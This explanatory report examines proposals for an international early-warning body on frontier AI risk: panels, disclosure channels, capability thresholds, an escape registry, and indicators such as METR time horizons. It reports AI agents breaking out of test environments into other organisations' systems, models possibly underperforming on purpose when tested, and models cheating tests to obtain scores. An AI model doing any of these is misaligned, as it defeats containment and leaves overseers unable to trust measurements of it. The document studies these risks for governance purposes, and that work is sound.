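# Could an international body issue early warnings on frontier AI risk that governments act on?

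## What is an early-warning report, and who assesses frontier AI risk now?

An early-warning system tells people about a danger while they can still act on it. Weather services run such systems for storms, health agencies run them for epidemics, and central banks watch for signs of financial crisis. Several governments and scientists now want one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They propose an international institution that would monitor these systems and warn states when danger rises. No such institution exists yet, though 22 countries adopted a declaration in September 2026 that points towards one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. For now, governments rely on a handful of bodies that assess AI risk, which is a different task from issuing warnings.

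### Warnings and their neighbours

An early warning is a statement that a specified harm is becoming more likely, made to someone who can still do something about it. For example, a river authority might phone the residents of a riverside street at noon to tell them that the water will probably reach their doors by midnight, so that they can carry their furniture upstairs. The time between the warning and the harm, here twelve hours, is called the lead time.

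Every five years, the same authority may also publish an assessment of which streets lie on the flood plain. An assessment is a periodic review of the state of knowledge, with no duty to raise an alarm. After a flood, the authority's engineers write an incident report, which records when the water came over the wall and which pump failed. The 70 per cent chance of heavy rain on Thursday in the evening weather bulletin is a forecast. It gives the probability of an event, and viewers have to work out whether the event threatens them.

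People debating AI move quickly between these. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight) broke out of a test at the American developer OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Outside investigators had published an incident report, an account of which agents did what and how they got out. It is a further inference that more capable agents might escape human control altogether. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, separated what scientists know about such risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where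 experts still disagree.

Assessors also blur the line between assessments and warnings. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. On the report's web page, the "central warning" is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. That may well be true, but it is the conclusion of an assessment. It specifies no particular harm or date, so a minister who read it would not know what to do or by when.

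### From detection to action

A warning has to pass through six steps. Somebody must detect a change, judge that it matters and issue a statement, and the addressee must then receive the statement, decide what to do and act. A flood warning can fail at any step. The river gauge may break, or the duty officer may mistake a real rise for a sensor fault. She may read the rise correctly but have to wait two hours for a manager's approval to call anyone. The call may go to a landline that nobody answers. A resident who does answer may stay put because he remembers two false alarms from last winter. His neighbour may believe the call and try to leave, but find the only road under water.

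A warning leads to action only if every step succeeds. If each step had a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, only about 53% of warnings would lead to action. Failures in the last two steps, where the addressee receives the warning but no action follows, are called the warning-response gap.

For frontier AI, every stage from detecting a risk to acting on a warning has weak points, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) documented many of them in its preliminary report. Risks are hard to detect because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, which would make it possible for them to deliberately underperform on dangerous skills. Risks are hard to judge because models now score almost perfectly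 on a growing number of standard tests, which can then no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, so a correct warning could reach a ministry where nobody can interpret it. A government that does decide to act may have few options, since private firms, often in another country, make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

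### Frontier AI and two kinds of systemic risk

The term "frontier AI" covers general-purpose systems, which can perform or adapt to a wide variety of tasks, but not narrow ones such as a program that screens retinal scans. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Few organisations can build such systems. By the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13, and private firms accounted for 91 per cent of the total. The United States also held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. A warning body would therefore be watching a small number of companies, mostly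 in the United States and China.

"Systemic risk" has two meanings in this field. The older one, familiar from finance, is the risk that a harm spreads through a whole system, as when one bank fails, its creditors fail, and soon sound banks are in trouble too. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes a similar risk, that a local failure of AI agents could spread across organisational and national boundaries.

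The second meaning of systemic risk is a legal one, from the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetical steps). Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model can carry the legal label even if no harm has spread, and a cascade could begin among many small agents that all fall far below the threshold.

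### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned this report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. About a hundred experts contribute. Some thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the content. A government can therefore object to a finding but cannot remove it.

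An interim version came out in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. In autumn 2025 the team added two shorter updates because a year between editions had proved too long. Asked in February 2026 what had changed since the previous edition, Bengio pointed to autonomous agents that run for long periods, hold credentials and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

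The writers may describe what general-purpose AI can do, what risks follow and how well the known safeguards work, but they do not recommend policies. An update can appear at short notice, so its form is close to that of a warning. However, the chair has no duty to publish one when an indicator passes an agreed level, and governments have no duty to reply.

### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets most of the Panel's rules. Forty members serve in their personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first are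 Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The Assembly had agreed on the resolution, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two Americans and two Chinese nevertheless sit on the Panel.

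The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026, published a preliminary report on 1 July, and promised its first comprehensive report for 2027. That is fast by the standards of such bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to produce its first report, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late-2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site.

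The resolution asks the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs whenever its members think them necessary. The Panel synthesises existing research, and the Assembly gave it no power to demand data from companies or states. Its remit excludes military AI, which the Panel says also rules out chemical and biological misuse insofar as it concerns the military domain. The Panel also may not tell governments what to do. The call to act at the July launch ("Do not wait") came from Secretary-General António Guterres in his own remarks, as the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) shows.

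The thematic brief is the closest instrument to an early warning. The Panel published its first on 21 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public. The Panel defined loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, and concluded that halting this one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. It declined to predict a severe case, but did not treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Governments can learn from the brief that the danger is real, but little about how soon it could occur.

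The Panel works by broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. A finding that experts from the United States, China, Russia and Senegal all accept is hard to dismiss as one country's agenda. But it is also likely to come later and be worded more mildly than one that needed only the ten most worried members to agree. In February, the British representative asked the members to decide among themselves how to write reports and handle disagreement, and to publish the procedure.

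The Panel's independence is also disputed. UN officials do not review or approve the findings, and members promise not to take instructions from any government. The Panel's July announcement goes further and describes the members as independent of any company. That is hard to reconcile with the membership of Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but does not bar those who have them. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Ukraine had earlier objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Some of this tension is unavoidable, because without industry the Panel would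 lose much of the relevant expertise. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that institutions wither when they fail to balance the two.

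### Institutes that test, and a monitor that counts

Unlike these two groups, AI security institutes run their own experiments on frontier models, sometimes before release. They are government bodies, and some countries call theirs safety institutes. Britain founded the first in November 2023. A year later, ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network to compare methods.

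An institute can report that a particular model did a particular dangerous thing in a test last week, which no panel of reviewers can do. But its access depends largely on the goodwill of developers, and it may have to keep what it learns confidential. The British institute is not a regulator, cannot block a release and does not certify any system as safe. Each institute answers to its own government, so a finding that alarms the British government may not reach the Kenyan one. The network could in principle pass the finding on, but it has no mandate to issue a joint warning, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts it among venues that are "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

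The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that collects reports, chiefly from the news, of AI systems causing harm. This method is cheap and public, but it overlooks most near misses, where a system almost caused harm, because they rarely reach the news unless the company involved discloses them. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* acknowledges that the hundreds of problems reported in such trackers are only a small part of the total. The monitor can show what has already gone wrong and how often the press covered it, but it does not assess what might happen next.

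### The evidence dilemma

All these bodies face what the International AI Safety Report in 2025 called the "evidence dilemma", a concept the UN Panel has since adopted. Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late for those decisions to help. Acting early risks creating rules that address the wrong danger and forgo real benefits, while waiting risks irreversible harm.

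Part of the difficulty is that AI advances quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to shorten the lag, including harder tests that resemble real work, monitoring of systems after release and better incident reporting.

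But faster measurement does not remove the problem for the gravest harms, most clearly biological weapons. The Panel finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but also that the extent of this risk remains poorly understood. Laboratory studies can narrow the uncertainty, but only an attack would settle the matter for a sceptic, and by then it would be too late to warn governments about it.

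## What kind of warning body has been proposed?

Since 2023, scientists, officials and technology executives have proposed at least six designs for a body that would monitor frontier AI. The designs range from full papers to a single sentence in a diplomatic statement, which has the most political support. Their proposers disagree about who should do the monitoring and what should trigger a warning, and most say little about how governments should respond to one.

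Suppose a developer testing an unreleased model discovers that it can break into hospital networks without human help. Depending on the warning body's design, a government might learn of this within a day, within a year or not at all.

### Scientific panels

The earliest proposals copied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists review published climate research and governments approve the summary. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called for a similar body for AI in September 2023. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same case in the *Financial Times*. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the IPCC had inspired his proposal for what became the International AI Safety Report.

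Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, doubted that any single panel could do everything people want from it, because those aims conflict. Governments more readily accept findings that they helped to write, but each additional government slows the writing and may weaken the text. Countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers would have little interest in a report on dangers alone. A broader report would interest them, but it would take longer and give participants more to disagree about. Peer review excludes weak research but also the newest results, many of which companies hold privately.

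Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would lead one on the benefits and risks of AI, which member states would help draft over a cycle of several years. A separate body led by independent scientists would publish the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. They saw three possible hosts for the yearly report, all imperfect. The network of AI security institutes was the obvious choice to continue the British-led effort, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well, but many countries are not members. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding.

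The slow process could never serve as an alarm. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Even at the slower of the doubling rates that the UN Panel cites, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow nearly 400-fold in five years. But Pouget and colleagues valued the process because officials who have argued over a text for years know what it means and whom to call in other capitals. That could make them more willing to act when somebody else raises an alarm.

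Governments have since built something like the two tracks, but the UN Panel reports yearly and without their approval, a combination that Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They feared that a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving states. The Panel's defenders can reasonably reply that line-by-line approval would have given the United States, which opposes the Panel, a chance to block any line it disliked.

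In the hospital case, either kind of panel would probably learn of the discovery when the developer published it, and would describe it in its next report. Pouget and colleagues wanted the yearly report to draw on company data as well as published work, but acknowledged that commercial interests could influence what companies share.

### A stability board

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Suleyman supported a scientific panel in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They also proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to deal with dangerous disruptions when they occur. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use that board to watch for threats to the financial system.

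The attraction of such a board is that its members would be officials with regulatory powers at home, so they could act on a warning themselves. A regulator on the board could open an investigation, whereas a panel of professors would have to get its message through to a ministry. But the board would have only the information its members could obtain. If no national regulator had the right to ask the developer about its March tests, the board would know nothing about the hospitals either. Bremmer and Suleyman also left open how serious a disruption would have to be and what obligations members would then have to one another, and the Financial Stability Board itself cannot bind its members.

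The name has since been reused with a different meaning. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts in September 2026 about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models. That sounds closer to a shared testing institute than to a group of crisis managers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which may explain the choice of name.

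### An observatory

In 2025 a group of experts, including Bengio, wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents. The report deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks. It recommends a Global AGI Observatory that would track progress towards AGI and give UN member states early warnings.

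Of the international designs, the observatory most explicitly makes early warning its purpose, but the experts described it only briefly. They did not define what it would have to observe before issuing a warning, or give it the right to enter a laboratory or demand a test result. It would also address all 193 member states, most of which have no frontier developer within their jurisdiction. A health minister in one of those states who learned about the hospital-hacking model could usefully tell her hospitals to update their software and disconnect old machines, but she could not stop the model's release.

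The experts proposed separate instruments for responding to warnings: a UN convention on AGI with tiers of risk that would call for proportionate international action, a system for certifying safe AGI, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. States would have to negotiate each of these. A convention takes far longer to agree on than an observatory takes to set up, so the observatory could well spend its first years issuing warnings that nobody is obliged to act on.

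### A disclosure channel

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, proposed that the United States set up a coordinator to collect reports of dual-use AI capabilities, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Developers and outside testers who discovered such a capability would report it to the coordinator, which would pass serious reports on to "defenders", the agencies and firms best placed to limit the harm. The proposal follows a practice in software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells the maker in private and gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing.

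This design handles the hospital case well. The coordinator could hear of the discovery in March and alert the companies that make hospital software, which could then close the holes before the model came out. Keeping the warning private also limits the harm from a false alarm, which would waste some engineers' time but not frighten the public. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether anyone acted.

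The analogy with software is also limited, because a software flaw usually has a repair that its maker can send out overnight. If the model could help somebody design a new pathogen, defenders might need years to develop a vaccine, and the coordinator's only quick option would be to keep the model off the market. The channel is also national. An American coordinator could warn American defenders, but a hospital in Nairobi would depend on the US government's willingness to share the warning.

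*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes another national plan, which goes further on the response. Developers would make a "national security case", a set of claims about the security of their system, and any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would then coordinate emergency containment if it thought that appropriate.

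Under this definition, officials do not have to list every danger in advance. If the developer had claimed that its model could not break into a secured network, the March test would contradict the claim and the 24-hour deadline would start. The deadline applies only to the report. Containment remains at the agency's discretion, but at least one identified official has to make a decision. A national legislature can impose this duty because it has courts and regulators to enforce it. An international body would have to rely on those of its members.

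### A meeting at a threshold

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at the UN's headquarters in New York. It makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and should give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

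A capability threshold is a level of skill, for example at hacking, that governments would agree on beforehand. Crossing it would trigger a meeting of diplomats, and none of the other international proposals has as clear a trigger. In the hospital case, the diplomats would meet if the thresholds covered hacking, somebody had tested the model, and the institution had accepted the result. The signatories did not settle who would do any of this or what the diplomats should decide. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call establishes no agency, specifies no thresholds and creates no compulsory testing regime.

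Støre has compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and its board can report a country to the UN Security Council. The AI institution would need similar powers for the comparison to hold, but the phrase "enable verification" doesn't specify whether inspectors are included. Secretary-General Guterres took no position on inspectors when he welcomed the initiative. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows that he urged member states to explore the institution, in much the same words as the Call.

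The list of signatories on the Finnish presidency's website, dated 21 September, covers the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It has 22 names, including two from Finland (Stubb and his prime minister) and von der Leyen, who signed for the Commission. Press reports differ on the number of countries. The dpa-AFX figure of 22 is probably a count of names. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission, which is the total if Finland is counted twice. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives Singapore, the EU and 19 others, which agrees with the list.

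France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India have not signed the statement, though it remained open for other leaders to join. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a model that crossed a threshold would very likely belong to a company in a country that has not signed.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the approach in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that politicians are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. A global agreement, he says, would take years to negotiate, while the companies could carry on as before. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against computer break-ins, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right about the timing, since the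 Call only asks states to explore an institution. But an EU or US prosecution punishes a company for what it has already done, and it would not give the Kenyan or Singaporean government advance warning of a more dangerous model. Governments could also enforce existing laws while working towards a global agreement.

France did sign a related text seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the launch of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, and six countries signed it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The other five (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had all signed the September statement. Ten companies also signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September statement among the efforts it builds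 on and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Macron named better sharing of alerts after serious incidents as one of his three priorities.

Having developers as signatories helps because they would be first to know about a discovery like the one in March. However, the Paris signatories did not agree on shared risk limits, so the threshold suggested in September still has no agreed value. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement.

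### A registry of escapes

Scientists including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, made the most recent proposal in an open letter published on 13 October 2026. The letter was about AI models that had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. It had around 400 signatories according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 463 from 34 countries according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, and 499 by 19 October according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

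The scientists want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet ("air gapped") by default. An international body would set standards for connecting them more safely. Developers would have to report every containment failure to this body, which would keep a record of them, and the reports would eventually become public.

The summer's incidents suggest why developers should have the duty to report. According to InfoCom, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies, two of which learned of the break-in from Anthropic. A registry that relied on victims to report might have missed both break-ins. In August, Meta confirmed a break-in of its own, which followed a similar mistake in its testing setup. If a registry had held Anthropic's report, its staff could have asked every other developer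 to check for the same mistake.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he has argued the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and do not point to an existential danger. A registry would still be useful if he is right, just as aviation authorities collect reports of engineering failures so that airlines can learn from one another's faults. But his view does bear on how governments should interpret the entries. If the registry recorded ten escapes in a year, LeCun would conclude that developers had set up their tests badly, while many of the signatories would see a reason to expect worse.

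In the hospital case, the registry would have nothing to record in March, because the model has not yet escaped. It would receive its first entry when the model escaped, and the public would hear of it later still. The scientists partly make up for this by asking developers to test models offline first, whether or not anyone has issued a warning. But the advice is not binding, and developers have a commercial reason to reconnect a model early, because it is less useful without internet access.

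### The designs compared

The table sets out what each proposal specifies. "Open" means that its proposers left the point for later.

| Design | Who sits on it | What it can see | What triggers a warning | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN process, Pouget and colleagues | Scientists and governments | Mainly published research | Nothing; a report every few years | UN member states | Nothing |
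| Yearly report, Pouget and colleagues | Independent scientists | Research, plus what companies and governments share | Nothing; a report every year | Governments and the public | Nothing |
| Geotechnology Stability Board, Bremmer and Suleyman | National regulators | What regulators can obtain at home | A dangerous disruption, level open | Its own members | Coordinate, on open terms |
| Global AGI Observatory | Open | Progress towards AGI; access open | Open | UN member states | Open |
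| Coordinated disclosure, O'Brien and colleagues | A national coordinator | Reports from developers and testers | Evidence of a dangerous capability | Agencies and firms able to limit harm | Follow up, in a manner they choose |
| *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* | A national agency | Reports within 24 hours | An event that weakens a security claim | The agency itself | Coordinate containment, if appropriate |
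| Institution in the Call for Control | UN member states | Open | A capability threshold, level open | States | Meet |
| Registry in the October letter | Open | Mandatory reports of containment failures | A containment failure | The body, later the public | Open |

The designs could work together. Reports to a national coordinator could supply the evidence that a threshold had been crossed, and ministers who had read a panel's yearly reports would come to the resulting meeting with some idea of what that evidence meant. Pouget and colleagues favoured such a division of labour between their own two reports, with shared advisers and observers, but warned that linking them too closely would let the slow process delay the fast one. Combining the designs would change little in the last column, though. Only the national incident regime gives an official a specific emergency measure to consider,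 and the official may decline to use it.

Politics explains much of this. A president visiting New York for a week can sign a promise to explore an institution, but a promise to halt a model's release would involve lawyers and parliament, and probably a dispute with the US government. There is also a principled case for leaving the response open. Pouget and colleagues hold that scientific assessors keep their credibility by staying out of policy. Experts might also hesitate to issue a warning if it would automatically shut down a product worth billions, and companies would dispute the measurements. But a body with no agreed response has to persuade governments again after each warning, during the weeks when they should be acting.

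Governments could choose a middle option, an "act or explain" rule, which none of the proposals contains. Whoever receives a warning would have to either do what it recommends or give reasons for not doing so. A minister who found the March test unconvincing could still let the model go on sale, but she would have to say why while others still had time to object.

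## Which indicators could show rising danger from frontier AI?

A capability threshold can trigger a diplomatic meeting only if someone has measured the capability. A warning body would therefore need indicators, which are quantities that people track because they expect them to change before harm occurs. Frontier AI has many candidates, from the length of task a model can finish to the number of incidents that companies report. None measures danger directly. Several have error ranges that cover more than a year of progress, and the companies being monitored produce much of the data.

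### The time horizon

The most quoted indicator is the time horizon, which expresses a model's skill as a length of human work. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays software engineers and other specialists to carry out test tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI model the same tasks, several times each. The model usually succeeds at the short tasks and fails at the long ones. Its 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its chance of success falls to one half.

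To find the point, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. In symbols, the chance *p* that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. Suppose that *h* is four hours and *b* is 0.7. The model then has a 67 per cent chance at a two-hour task and a 33 per cent chance at an eight-hour one. Its chance reaches 80 per cent only at tasks of about one hour, so its 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. An employer who wants reliable work would look at the shorter figure. A criminal who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed once should look well beyond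 the longer one.

The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of four months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses common misreadings of these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works alone, and the model usually finishes faster than a human would. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would need less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours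 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Two outside reanalyses suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR treats the times humans take on its tasks as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

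Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A warning body could better defend a trigger based on how fast time horizons grow than one based on a number of hours, but it would have to allow for some doublings being easier than others.

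The technology writer Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that tests a computer can score favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons derived from benchmarks (standard tests) are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR accepts part of this argument. In its follow-up work, AI agents performed substantially worse when scored on the overall quality of their work.

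Naam's point is a strong argument against reading the chart as a forecast of mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about hacking. A break-in is more like a METR task than ordinary office work is, in that the attacker either gets in or doesn't and can keep trying.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, tries to measure some of the messier work. Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models lag behind on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

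The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, against 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The index is good for ranking models and spotting a change of pace. But its points have no natural unit, and nobody can say what a model becomes able to do at 170 that it could not do at 165, so a minister would find it hard to justify an emergency meeting because of a rise in the score.

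### Saturated tests, cheating and test software

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough long tasks, and METR keeps running out of such tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January revision, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the enlarged set was already nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

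An interval from 5 to 66 hours spans nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. If governments had agreed to meet when a model reached 24 hours, they could not have told whether Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level or was as much as nine months short of it. The November update may have delayed this problem, but longer tasks are expensive to make because METR has to find people to spend days or weeks on each one. The alternative is to rely on experts' guesses of how long each task would take.

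Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. Models sometimes find a way to get the score without doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to catch these attempts, then has to decide how to count them. When it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that decision. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 18 months of growth at the four-month doubling rate.

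No rule for scoring cheated attempts is obviously right. Counting them as failures may understate the model's skill, since it might have managed the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. A warning body should probably publish the full range of horizon estimates that these rules produce, along with the rate of cheating, which may matter more than the horizon.

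Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory during a test. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI learns unfamiliar puzzle games, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose the harness that works best. A warning trigger that did not specify the harness would invite disputes over whether a model had met it, just when governments needed to act.

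### Dangerous skills

General capability is only a rough guide to danger, so some testers measure harmful skills directly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking in two ways. It gives models separate tasks, with difficulty measured by how long a human expert would need, and it places them in "ranges", simulated computer networks where a model must complete many steps to reach a target. Ranges are closer to real attacks, but their results can still overstate the danger if nobody is defending the network, or understate it if testers give the model too little computing time.

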